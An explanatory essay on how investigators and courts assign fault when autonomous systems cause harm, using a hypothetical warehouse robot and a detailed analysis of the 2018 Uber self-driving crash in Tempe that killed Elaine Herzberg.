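# Who is at fault when an autonomous system fails: what investigators should ask about its model of the world, its interface, its testing and the risks known at deployment

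## What it means to find fault, and the four questions to ask

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts for some period without a human command for each action. Examples include driverless cars, warehouse robots and AI programs that operate other software. When one harms someone, investigators, courts and the companies involved have to work out who, if anyone, failed to take proper care. This is harder than with an ordinary tool because nobody chose the harmful act when it happened. People made the important choices weeks or years earlier, when they wrote the requirements, picked the sensors, planned the tests and approved the release.

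In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot carrying pallets strikes a worker who is kneeling in an aisle to pick up spilled tins, and breaks her hip. The shift manager could write on the accident form that the robot failed to stop, or that the worker knelt in a robot aisle without looking round. Both would be true. But the robot's software recognised people by their upright outline and classed anything low as a carton. The robot slowed to a crawl near people but kept its speed near cartons, passing them with ten centimetres to spare. The supervisor's screen showed a static obstacle and gave no alarm. The maker had tested the robot only around staff who stood or walked. A month earlier, a technician had reported two near misses with kneeling workers, but the warehouse, in its busy season, had left the robots at full speed.

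An investigation can end too early by blaming the robot, which owes nobody a duty of care, or by blaming the nearest worker for carelessness. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the habit of blaming the nearest person. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes it as a strategy that shields a technology from blame at the expense of the nearest convenient human, whether or not that human could have prevented the harm.

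### Cause, fault and liability

A cause is a factor without which the harm would not have happened, or would have been less likely or less severe. Fault is a person's or organisation's failure to take reasonable care, given what they knew or should have known. Liability is a legal duty to pay or be punished, and it does not always depend on fault. An employer, for instance, can owe damages for an employee's carelessness.

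A person can help to cause a failure without being to blame for it. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023), in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident*, imagine a database of more than 100,000 road-sign photographs, some of them mislabelled through human error. Engineers use it to train a self-driving car, which then crashes because it fails to recognise a stop sign. The people who compiled the database helped to cause the crash, but they never expected anyone to use it where lives were at stake. It makes more sense to blame the engineers, who chose an unsuitable source. To assign blame, investigators need to know what each person's job required of them, which Ryan Conmy and colleagues call role responsibility. This can be hard to establish in a large organisation, even in principle, because so many people contribute to each outcome.

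### Who investigates, and for what

Some of the most detailed public accounts of these failures come from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends changes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nature of investigation*, its investigations have no adverse parties and are not meant to determine the "rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity". A separate statute bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

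The board determines a probable cause and contributing factors. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), on a death in Tempe, Arizona, lists a test operator's inattention as the probable cause and the company's weak safety management as a contributing factor. The report supplies evidence about who did what and what followed, but it does not rank the parties by guilt. The board leaves it to others to decide whether each of them fell short of the care they owed.

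Other institutions examine failures for their own purposes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, looks for unreasonable risks in particular features and oversees recalls. It does not approve cars before sale, and Koopman and Widen observe that it commonly pursues a recall only after a substantial number of complaints. Civil courts decide who compensates whom, and prosecutors decide whether anyone's conduct deserves punishment. Companies investigate to repair their systems. They usually hold the best data, but they have a stake in the findings.

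### The four questions

The decisions behind a failure mostly leave written traces, and four questions help to find them.

*Was the domain model accurate?* A system's domain model is its set of assumptions about what exists in its surroundings, how those things behave and what state they are in. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adopts the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's idea that accidents often happen when a controller's model does not match the process it controls. The controller then issues an unsafe command, omits a necessary one, acts at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. The warehouse robot omitted a command to slow down because its model did not include kneeling people. An investigator would look for the requirements documents, the list of object categories and the rule the software applies to each category.

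A model only needs to be accurate under the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. Engineers call these conditions (places, speeds, weather, tasks) the operational design domain. If the robot's domain included aisles where people pick goods by hand, its designers gave it an incomplete model. If the maker had restricted it to aisles without people, investigators should look instead at whoever sent it elsewhere, and at whether anything in the design would have stopped them.

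*Was the human interface adequate?* The interface is everything people use to learn what the system is doing and to direct, correct or stop it. Dobbe writes that any controller, human or automatic, needs a goal, a way to observe the state of the process, a way to change it, and a model of how it behaves. A human supervisor also needs a model of the automation. Interface designs show what a supervisor could have seen, and alert logs show what appeared and when. The timing matters because an alarm one second before impact is useless to someone who needs two seconds to reach the stop button. Training records and shift patterns are also relevant, because supervisors' attention declines when a system works well most of the time, which researchers call automation complacency.

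*Was the testing adequate?* Test plans, test data and coverage records show which conditions the developers tested and which they left out. Grimm, Hartzog and Smart (2017) borrow three kinds of test from software engineering in *An Education Model of Reasonable and Good-Faith Effort for Autonomous Systems*. Unit tests check one component, such as a person detector. Integration tests check the whole assembly, and regression tests check that a change has not broken behaviour that used to be correct. A robot can pass every unit test and still fail as a whole, so a pass rate means little unless investigators know what the tests covered.

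*Were known risks dealt with before deployment?* The evidence is in hazard lists, near-miss reports and the minutes or messages in which someone approved the release. Many safety-critical projects also produce a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. A safety case is written to look ahead, but Ryan Conmy and colleagues point out that after an accident it can help to show whether everyone did what they should have done. The technician's two reports make the warehouse case much worse for whoever read them, because they show that someone knew of the danger and kept the robots running. Without those reports, the failure to allow for a kneeling worker might pass as an oversight.

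### How to judge a decision

Finding the decision that led to harm does not show that it was a bad one. Negligence law, which deals with carelessness, starts with foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person in the decision-maker's position could have anticipated this kind of harm. The next step is to compare the risk with the trouble of avoiding it.

The best-known statement of the comparison comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a US appeals court ruling about a barge, the Anna C, that broke loose in New York Harbor in January 1944 and sank. The bargee, the man in charge of her, had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the injury if she did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent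 if

B < P × L.

Suppose a software change would make the warehouse robots slow down near any low object they cannot identify, and the lost time would cost $12,000 a year. Without the change, the yearly chance of a serious collision is 4 per cent, and such a collision does $500,000 of harm, so the expected harm is 0.04 × $500,000 = $20,000 a year. If the change cuts the chance to 1 per cent, it prevents 0.03 × $500,000 = $15,000 of that harm. That exceeds $12,000, so leaving out the change is negligent. Fencing off the aisles as well, at $60,000 a year, would prevent at most the remaining $5,000, so leaving out the fences is not negligent under the formula.

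The result depends heavily on the estimate of P. If the maker had reasonably put the original chance at 2 per cent, and the chance after the change at half a per cent, the precaution would have saved only $7,500 and failed the test. Near-miss reports matter because they raise the probability that a reasonable person would have used in the calculation. Hand offered the algebra only to bring the notion "into relief", and he decided the case on its facts. Crews were constantly shifting barges in a crowded wartime harbour during short January days, so he thought it fair to require a man aboard during the working hours of daylight.

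In product law, a related question is whether the design itself was defective. US courts have used two tests for this, which Vladeck (2014) compares in *Machines Without Principals*. Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk at a cost in proportion to the benefit. Vladeck applies both tests to a 1957 case in which a Mrs Arnold hurried into the path of a car in New Orleans, but he replaces the human driver with a computer. If the industry standard is that a car should avoid anything it detects 12 feet away, and this car's sensors could detect her at 15 feet but it still hit her, she would probably win under either test. If instead the standard assumes detection at 15 feet and the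 sensors detected her only at 12, she would need one expert to prove that a better design was feasible and another to prove that it was worth the money, and she might still lose.

Meeting the industry's standard is not a complete defence because, as Hand wrote in an earlier opinion, "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting available devices. A good average record also does not excuse a particular failure. Koopman and Widen give the example of a driver who runs a red light while drunk and is at fault despite forty years of clean driving.

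Published safety standards provide a more specific yardstick. ISO 21448 addresses harm involving road vehicles when nothing has broken but the intended function was not good enough for the situation. UL 4600 covers the evaluation of autonomous products and calls for a safety case. Koopman and Widen note that such standards do not dictate a particular technology. They require developers to analyse and mitigate hazards, and a developer can hardly call a danger unforeseeable once an international standard describes it. US law has not historically required carmakers to follow these standards, so a departure from one is evidence of fault but not proof. The current version of ISO 21448 was published in 2022, so it would be unfair to judge a 2018 decision by its text.

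### Fault as a failure to test and to tell

All of this depends on foreseeability, and developers cannot foresee everything that a complex autonomous system will do. Smart, Grimm and Hartzog (2021), two roboticists and a law professor, start from that difficulty in *An Education Theory of Fault for Autonomous Systems*. A camera measures only light, so a red ball under a white lamp and a white ball under a red lamp can look the same to a robot. A household thermostat follows a mathematical model with three parameters, and a small turn of the dial has a small effect. An image-recognition network has millions of parameters, and its response to a new input need not fall between its responses to similar inputs that its developers have tried. Developers therefore have less control over their products than a maker of band saws has. They do control how much they test and what they tell other people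 about the limits they find, and Smart and colleagues base fault on those choices.

Their theory has three parties. Developers make the sensors and algorithms, procurers assemble them into a product for a particular use, and end-users operate it. Among them four kinds of failure can occur, which the paper illustrates with the 2016 death of Joshua Brown, whose Tesla drove into a white truck on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system:

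- A syntactic failure is a failure to identify things in the world, as when the sensors take the truck for a cloud.
- A semantic failure is a failure to translate human intentions into software, such as the intention to detect everything that the car might run into.
- A testing failure is the absence or bad conduct of a necessary test, here one with back-lit white objects.
- A warning failure is a failure to tell people about limits and avoidable dangers, such as the position of the sun in which the sensors cannot cope.

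Developers must tell procurers how the system translates a word like "person" into sensor readings, and when that translation fails. Procurers must specify the conditions of use in terms that match what the sensors can detect, and developers must then report how they turned the specification into algorithms. Procurers must also tell end-users where the product is safe. If no warning could work, as when a car hands control back to a driver who has stopped paying attention, the procurer must make the product safe without one or start the design again.

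Grimm and colleagues illustrate the exchange with a robot that patrols a factory for intruders. The procurer lists the nouns and verbs that matter, and the developer writes an implementation next to each. "Equipment" becomes anything other than a wall that a knee-height laser detects. The developer must then disclose that the laser has trouble with tall, thin objects and with bright daylight. Either the procurer rules out such objects and sunlit areas, or the developer adds a vertical scanner. Writing down the rules also exposes a semantic failure, because the robot would challenge the same person repeatedly until someone added the verb "track". The list of assumptions includes the case of a person who crouches or sits, with extra tests for it. A warehouse robot maker who had gone through the exercise would have come across the case of the kneeling worker while writing the list.

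The four kinds of failure correspond only roughly to the four questions.

| Question | Nearest failure in the theory | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Was the domain model accurate? | Syntactic and semantic | A system can recognise every object and still mispredict how it will move; some semantic failures concern goals and not surroundings |
| Was the human interface adequate? | Warning | Most warnings come before use; an interface must also alert people during use and leave them the time and means to act |
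| Was the testing adequate? | Testing | A close fit |
| Were known risks dealt with before deployment? | Warning, in part | Disclosing a risk is different from removing it, and no category covers the decision to release |

The most serious gap is in the bottom row. A company could document a hazard, inform its customers and release the product anyway. Smart and colleagues say that parties who know a system is unpredictable must respond with more testing, safeguards or adequate warnings, but they give no separate name to the failure to do so. The theory also describes distinct parties passing information along a chain. When one company writes the software, builds the vehicle and employs the person who supervises it, the failure to pass on information occurs between its departments.

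Under the theory, developers still weigh costs, because nobody can test every condition. Smart and colleagues accept that developers choose tests by comparing the cost of each with the likelihood of the condition and the risk of not testing for it, which is close to Hand's comparison. They call their proposal a provocation and leave open which tests matter most and what exactly counts as a failure.

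### The case for not looking for fault

Strict liability makes a producer pay for the harm its product causes whether or not anyone was careless. Vladeck, one of its best-known advocates for autonomous machines, wants it only for accidents that nobody can trace to a human error in design, manufacture, programming or instructions. He thinks ordinary product law can handle the others. In his example, the designers have instructed a car to avoid hitting a person at all costs, even by steering into a wall, but the car brakes gently and hits her. No part has failed, and the victim has little hope of proving that a better design existed.

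He gives four reasons why the makers should pay in such a case. A person hurt through no fault of her own deserves redress. The makers can absorb the loss or spread it among their customers through the price. Everyone saves the expense of litigating a fault that no one can establish. And a predictable rule may encourage innovation more than an uncertain search for who is at fault. Because different companies may supply the sensors, the software and the car, he would have them share the cost.

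Vladeck concedes that there may be no accidents in this class, because courts can infer a defect from a pattern of failures. Toyota received more than 60,000 complaints of sudden acceleration. Engineers never isolated a defect, but an Oklahoma jury still awarded $3 million in 2013. In *Just Strict Liability*, Tilley (2022) defends the rule on broader ground. She argues that even a reasonable actor wrongs other people by handing the task of taking care to something that cannot care, and she includes AI among her examples.

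Smart and colleagues find many of the arguments for strict liability valid and allow that it might be the best approach. They offer their own theory as an additional way to justify shifting a loss. Strict liability can get the warehouse worker her money without an inquiry into object categories, and it gives the maker a financial reason to hold one. But it does not identify which decision the maker should change, so someone still has to trace the failure back.

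### Hindsight and the counterfactual test

After an accident, investigators know which of many possible failures occurred. The kneeling worker now looks like an obvious test case, but beforehand she was one entry in a long list of postures, loads and lighting conditions. Dobbe, citing the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, connects this hindsight bias with the habit of blaming operators. People focus on what the operator did wrong and neglect what made sense in the circumstances. Hindsight bias can be just as unfair to engineers and managers. The best protection is to work from dated records and judge each decision by what its maker knew, or should have known, at the time. It also helps to ask whether the same decision would have looked careless if nothing had gone wrong.

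Investigators use the counterfactual test to establish cause, by asking whether a different decision would have prevented the harm. To apply it, an investigator names one decision and an alternative that was open at the time, then works out what would have followed if everything else had stayed the same. The Second Circuit's ruling on the barge Anna C is a good example. The court found that the bargee, had he been aboard, would not have kept her from breaking adrift, because the two men who checked her mooring lines would have ignored his protests. His absence therefore did not cause the collision in which a tanker's propeller holed her. But it did cause the sinking, because he would have gone below, found the leak and called for help, and two tugs with pumps were close enough to keep her afloat. The owner therefore bore a third of the loss from the sinking and none of the loss from the collision.

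A decision that passes the test is a cause. Whether it was also a fault depends on whether the harm was foreseeable and how burdensome the alternative would have been. More than one decision can pass. In the warehouse, a better object list, a lower speed limit or a prompt response to the technician might each have spared the worker, and finding one cause doesn't rule out the others. The test can also miss a cause when two safeguards fail together. If the robot's alarm was broken and the supervisor had left the room, neither repairing the alarm nor keeping the supervisor at the desk would have been enough alone. Investigators have to consider both changes together to see that both failures mattered.

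Dobbe, following Leveson, objects more generally that describing an accident as a chain of events draws attention to technical faults and operator errors and away from the organisation around them. Investigators can correct for this by applying the test to budgets, staffing and release dates as well as to the last few seconds. Answers about the organisation will be less certain, because a larger safety team might or might not have caught the problem. Answers about the last few seconds are often only probable too. The NTSB found that an attentive operator in Tempe "would likely have had sufficient time" to avoid the crash or soften the impact.

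## The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes this as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which the ride-hailing company Uber had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to be ready to take over. The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. It was travelling at 44 mph on a dry, lit road with a 45 mph limit.

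The NTSB found no mechanical defect in the car, and the driving system reported no failures during the trip. Everything worked as Uber had designed it to. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of what older disasters can teach AI developers, points out that many accidents happen without any part breaking. In Tempe, the explanation lies in the design and in the organisation that approved it.

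### The last 5.6 seconds

The car carried radar, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. When these detected something, the software labelled it a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and then predicted its path from its earlier positions and a goal that suited its label. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, was normally assigned the goal of continuing along it. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", which it treated as stationary, or to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still work out from a pedestrian's movement that she was crossing, but only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian, because it ignored her earlier positions after every change of label.

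The NTSB reconstructed the approach from the car's own data.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
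| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency detected, braking held back |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alarm sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly towards the end because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. She was walking across the road throughout, but the software never predicted that she would cross it. Each time the software changed her label, it began tracking her as a new object, with no record of her earlier movement. Whenever a label lasted long enough for the software to register movement, it treated her as travelling along the road, as vehicles and bicycles in a lane usually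 do.

The safety engineer Ladkin (2019) remarked in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe* that this design left no room for a rule for recognizing that something is about to be in the way, whatever it is. Ladkin thought a decent hazard-identification exercise would have exposed both the missing history and the lack of a category for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Herzberg was crossing illegally, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to the crosswalk 380 feet to the north. But the median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash. Uber had approved the car for urban roads, by day or night, at up to 45 mph. People cross such roads where they shouldn't, so the domain model was wrong for the conditions in which Uber had chosen to operate.

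### Why the car did not brake

Uber limited the software's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car took 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed. The Volvo itself could brake at about 9 m/s² on that stretch of road.

If avoiding a collision would require exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and withheld braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If the danger remained, the software braked up to its limits only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, rather than braking hard just to soften the impact.

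How early did the car have to start braking? A speed of 44 mph is 19.7 metres per second, and at a steady 7 m/s² the stopping distance is

v² / 2a = 19.7² / (2 × 7) ≈ 28 m.

At 19.7 metres per second, the car covers 28 metres in 1.4 seconds, so it had to start braking at least 1.4 seconds before impact. Because of the jerk limit, the car travels about 25 metres while the braking builds up and slows only to 14.8 metres per second. It then needs another 16 metres to stop, for a total of 41 metres, or 2.1 seconds of driving at the original speed.

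At 2.1 seconds before impact, the software classified Herzberg as a bicycle travelling along the next lane. At 1.4 seconds, it classified her as an unknown stationary object that the car could steer around. Neither classification called for braking. The software detected the emergency at 1.2 seconds, when the car could no longer stop in time.

The car only had to slow enough for Herzberg to get out of its way. Macrae cites a police calculation that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be clear of the car, which takes about half a second. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when it detected the emergency. If it had braked at the full 7 m/s² from that instant, it would have reached her nearly half a second later than it did, at a little under 20 mph instead of 39. If the braking had built up at Uber's permitted rate, the car would still have hit her at about 35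 mph. Once the one-second pause was over, even instant full braking would have reduced its speed by only about 3 mph.

The counterfactual test misleads here if an investigator applies it to one rule at a time, because each rule then looks harmless. Had Uber removed only the pause, the software would have calculated that it could not avoid the collision within its limits, and it would not have braked hard. Had Uber removed only the ban on braking to soften an impact, the braking would have started 0.2 seconds before the collision and achieved almost nothing. A higher jerk limit would not have helped on its own either. Together, the rules took away the car's last chance to miss her or hit her more slowly.

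*Designing Accountable Systems* (Kacianka, 2021) proposes handling such cases with a structural causal model, a set of variables with functions that determine the value of each from the others. Investigators combine the model with a formal definition of cause that is more careful than the counterfactual test.

Uber added the pause because it was worried about false alarms. A car that brakes violently for no reason is also dangerous, and Ladkin noted that it would invite rear-end collisions. Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents involving its self-driving cars between September 2016 and March 2018. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the Uber car, although the NTSB does not say how many of these followed sudden braking. The board accepted that a brief pause could be technically reasonable, but it objected that Uber had combined the pause with a decision not to soften impacts,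 and had left so little else to protect people if the operator failed to act.

### What the operator could see and do

Uber relied on the operator in an emergency but gave her almost no warning of one. No alert sounded when action suppression began, which Macrae classes as "invisible automation". The only alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact. An alarm at the start of action suppression would have given her 1.2 seconds, still very little for someone looking elsewhere. A useful warning had to come earlier, while the software was repeatedly reclassifying what was ahead. But the tablet beside the steering wheel displayed only the route and the car's movement along it.

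Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car. One watched the road while the other sat in the passenger seat and noted anything unusual on a laptop. The tablet reduced note-taking to one or two touches, so Uber gave both tasks to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road from time to time to make notes, and she had no colleague to spot a hazard or notice that she had stopped watching.

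The in-car camera showed the operator looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, on the stretch of North Mill Avenue where the car crashed one lap later. In the last three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the impact, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

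The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. Researchers have found such complacency among air traffic controllers, pilots and people monitoring simulated industrial plants. Improving a system can therefore make its supervisor less reliable. This operator had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. Nothing had gone badly enough to make her more wary, and Uber had given her an award for her performance at the end of 2017.

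Complacency probably made watching television at the wheel seem safe to the operator, but it doesn't fully explain why she did it. She had put the phone in the console before the drive, and the streaming began before the car reached a public road, so she chose to break a rule she knew about. It is also unclear whether the car was reliable enough to make anyone complacent. Macrae cites press reports that Uber's cars needed a human to intervene every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash. If those reports are right, operators were regularly reminded that the software could not drive without help. But on this trip, the last disengagement came more than 19 minutes before the impact.

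Even a well-designed alert might not have saved Herzberg, because the software recognised the danger so late. The more serious weakness was that Uber relied mainly on one operator's constant attention to prevent a collision, but did little to check that the operator was paying attention. A camera in the car recorded the operator's glances, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers.

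### Testing, and the dangers Uber already knew about

Uber's cars had driven the crash route about 50,000 times, but this driving did not test whether the software could handle a person crossing in the dark with a bicycle. Macrae found that Uber could put new software on public roads without the software first passing a defined set of track tests. According to press reports, Uber also gave simulation a low priority and had disbanded a team of drivers who tried the cars in difficult situations. Uber would therefore discover many of the software's limitations on public roads, where they put other road users at risk.

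Some of those limitations were predictable. Uber trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which played jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely met real jaywalkers while the cars were driving themselves. Uber had prepared its staff for jaywalkers but had not designed its software to expect them, so the crash is hard to excuse as unforeseeable. This fits Kroll and colleagues' observation that people usually knew of the hazards before a disaster and failed to act on them.

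Volvo had fitted the XC90 with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber arranged for both to switch off whenever its software was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system active. In the simulations, the warning came 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. The car missed her in 17 of the 20 runs because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

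These results need some caution because Volvo had an interest in the outcome, and its simulation assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian who walked at a constant pace in a straight line. The car was also going very slightly faster than the 43 mph maximum for the pedestrian system. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably at least have made the collision much less severe.

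Uber had technical reasons for switching off Volvo's safety system. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands over the other's. Ladkin was scathing about the object labels but more sympathetic on this point, because analysing every way in which two safety systems might interact can be an enormous task. He still thought that using different radar frequencies would have been a better solution. Uber made that change after the crash and agreed with Volvo which system should have priority. Its cars were back on the road, with Volvo's system active, nine months after the crash.

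The later repair shows that the alternative was feasible, but not that Uber could have had it ready by March 2018. In the meantime, Uber could have compensated by keeping a second operator in the car or testing at lower speeds. Instead, it removed the second operator about five months before the crash and disabled Volvo's automatic braking, which was in some respects better at avoiding collisions than Uber's own software.

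Nobody at Uber was responsible for assessing the combined effect of these decisions. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The NTSB treated all of this as a matter of safety culture, meaning the shared values, attitudes and skills that determine how an organisation deals with risk. The investigators had specific evidence that Uber's safety culture was poor. For instance, Uber had a policy of testing operators for drugs but had never tested the operator of this car, even after the crash.

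The most telling evidence is that Uber's managers knew before the crash that operators used their phones in moving cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phone use. The true number was probably higher, because spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report that something was wrong. Breaking the ban was a dismissal offence, but Uber dismissed nine of the operators and retrained the other nine. Managers also had cameras that could detect phone use, and they had recently made each operator the only person in the car.

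Macrae also cites press reports that go further than the board's findings. Some near misses went unreviewed for days, including one in which a test car drove on the pavement. An experienced manager warned that Uber had too many cars on the road to analyse all their incidents, and a few days before the crash recommended sharing safety information more widely. Staff who thought the cars unsafe had no authority to stop the testing. Much of this came from insiders speaking to reporters, so it carries less weight than the board's findings, but it is consistent with them.

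When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had changed most of what the investigation would criticise:

- The software kept an object's history when the label changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.
- Action suppression had gone. The car would brake hard to soften an impact, and the jerk limit had risen from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Each car had two operators again, and a camera sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.
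- Uber had set up a separate safety department under an experienced manager, and it limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph.

Uber also replayed the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, predicted that she would cross, and stopped in time. The engineers knew exactly which accident to prevent, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would have handled a new hazard. It does suggest that Uber was capable of correcting the mistakes in the domain model.

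### Who was held to account

Kacianka recounts that the police first blamed Herzberg, because crossing there was illegal, and that attention then moved to the operator. Volvo stressed that Uber had turned off Volvo's braking system. Velodyne, which made the lidar, said its product could detect a pedestrian but did not decide when to brake.

The NTSB, whose job is not to assign blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed three failings at Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against automation complacency. It attributed all three to the company's safety culture. Two further factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and the state's weak oversight of testing. Her blood contained a high level of methamphetamine, but investigators could not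 establish whether she had failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to slow down.

Arizona did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car, and Uber had not applied. California required a permit, and officials could ask for more information before granting one. After the crash, Pennsylvania introduced a voluntary review that asked companies testing above 25 mph for either a second operator or enhanced training. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, Arizona had suspended Uber but had not changed its rules, so another company could still have tested cars as Uber had.

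Only the operator faced criminal consequences. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, *What's my role?*, 2024). The operator was indicted for negligent homicide and eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment. Herzberg's family settled a civil claim with Uber, which did not admit liability. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity because no court examined whether the company had been negligent.

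### Was the operator a moral crumple zone?

This appears to be a clear example of Elish's moral crumple zone. Uber designed the software, set the braking rules, switched off a safety system and halved the crew, but a court punished the person in the driver's seat. Ryan and colleagues use a similar term, "liability sink", for an operator who absorbs the blame for outputs someone else was responsible for creating.

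Elish's idea is strongest when the human had little real control, but the evidence suggests that the operator in Tempe had more than that. Nothing blocked the view between Herzberg and the car. Four nights later a police officer drove the same car slowly towards the site and, from 637 feet away, could see a colleague in dark clothes standing at the edge of the road with a bicycle. The officer knew what to look for, but the investigators allowed for less than perfect vigilance in the operator. Because drivers in a bend tend not to look far outside their own lane, the investigators counted the time available only from when the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before impact. They concluded that an attentive operator would have had between two and four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

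That estimate may even be too strict. The board seems to have counted back from the impact by the full 2.1 seconds that the Volvo needed to stop under maximum braking. But the stopping distance was only about 21 metres, which the car would have covered in 1.1 seconds at its original speed. That would have given the operator roughly another second to see Herzberg and get her foot to the brake. Steering or partial braking might have been enough even later. She looked up about one second before the impact, which was just too late.

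In one of Kacianka's causal models of a self-driving car, the human can take control at any time. In another, the machine can override the human, and in a third the human has no influence on the car. An arrow in these models means that one thing can affect another. If no arrow runs from the driver to the car's path, the driver cannot be accountable for where it goes. A model of the Tempe car would include that arrow, because the operator could disengage the software immediately by touching the brake or turning the wheel, and she had been trained to do both.

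It is therefore reasonable to hold the operator partly at fault. The finding that an attentive operator could have avoided the crash helps in judging her, but it is a weaker defense of Uber than it may appear. Uber's fault depends on what it should have expected of the people it employed, who worked long shifts with little to do. Research had consistently shown that people are poor at this kind of monitoring, and it was easy to find. Uber had also caught 18 of its own operators on their phones. A safety measure that works only if people behave unusually well is a poor one, and its designer can't defend it by showing that it would have worked if they had.

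Elish's crumple zone argument therefore fails as a defence of the operator, but it describes what happened afterwards rather well. The operator deserved some of the blame, but a criminal court considered only her conduct and not the decisions that had made her inattention so dangerous.

### Two ways of mapping the responsibility

Macrae tries to explain why Uber made those decisions. He analysed 48 public documents, including the NTSB's reports, Uber's safety reviews and press investigations, and sorted the sources of risk into five groups: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people knew) and cultural. He also draws links between these groups. Press reports describe intense pressure inside Uber to add self-driving miles, a figure that the industry and newspapers followed closely. Macrae connects this pressure to the removal of the second operator, which put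 more cars on the road. In November 2017, managers reportedly set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride, and within days engineers had reduced the car's ability to brake in an emergency.

Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, which is a safety reason. If the press reports are right, passenger comfort and a forthcoming demonstration for the new chief executive also mattered. In that case, the burden of precaution under the negligence test includes some uncomfortable rides, and avoiding them is a weak excuse for accepting a greater risk to pedestrians. But the evidence on motives is the least secure part of the record, and Macrae himself calls his framework provisional. The framework also spreads responsibility widely, since it explains how pressure, structure and belief reinforced each other but not who should have refused to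 go along.

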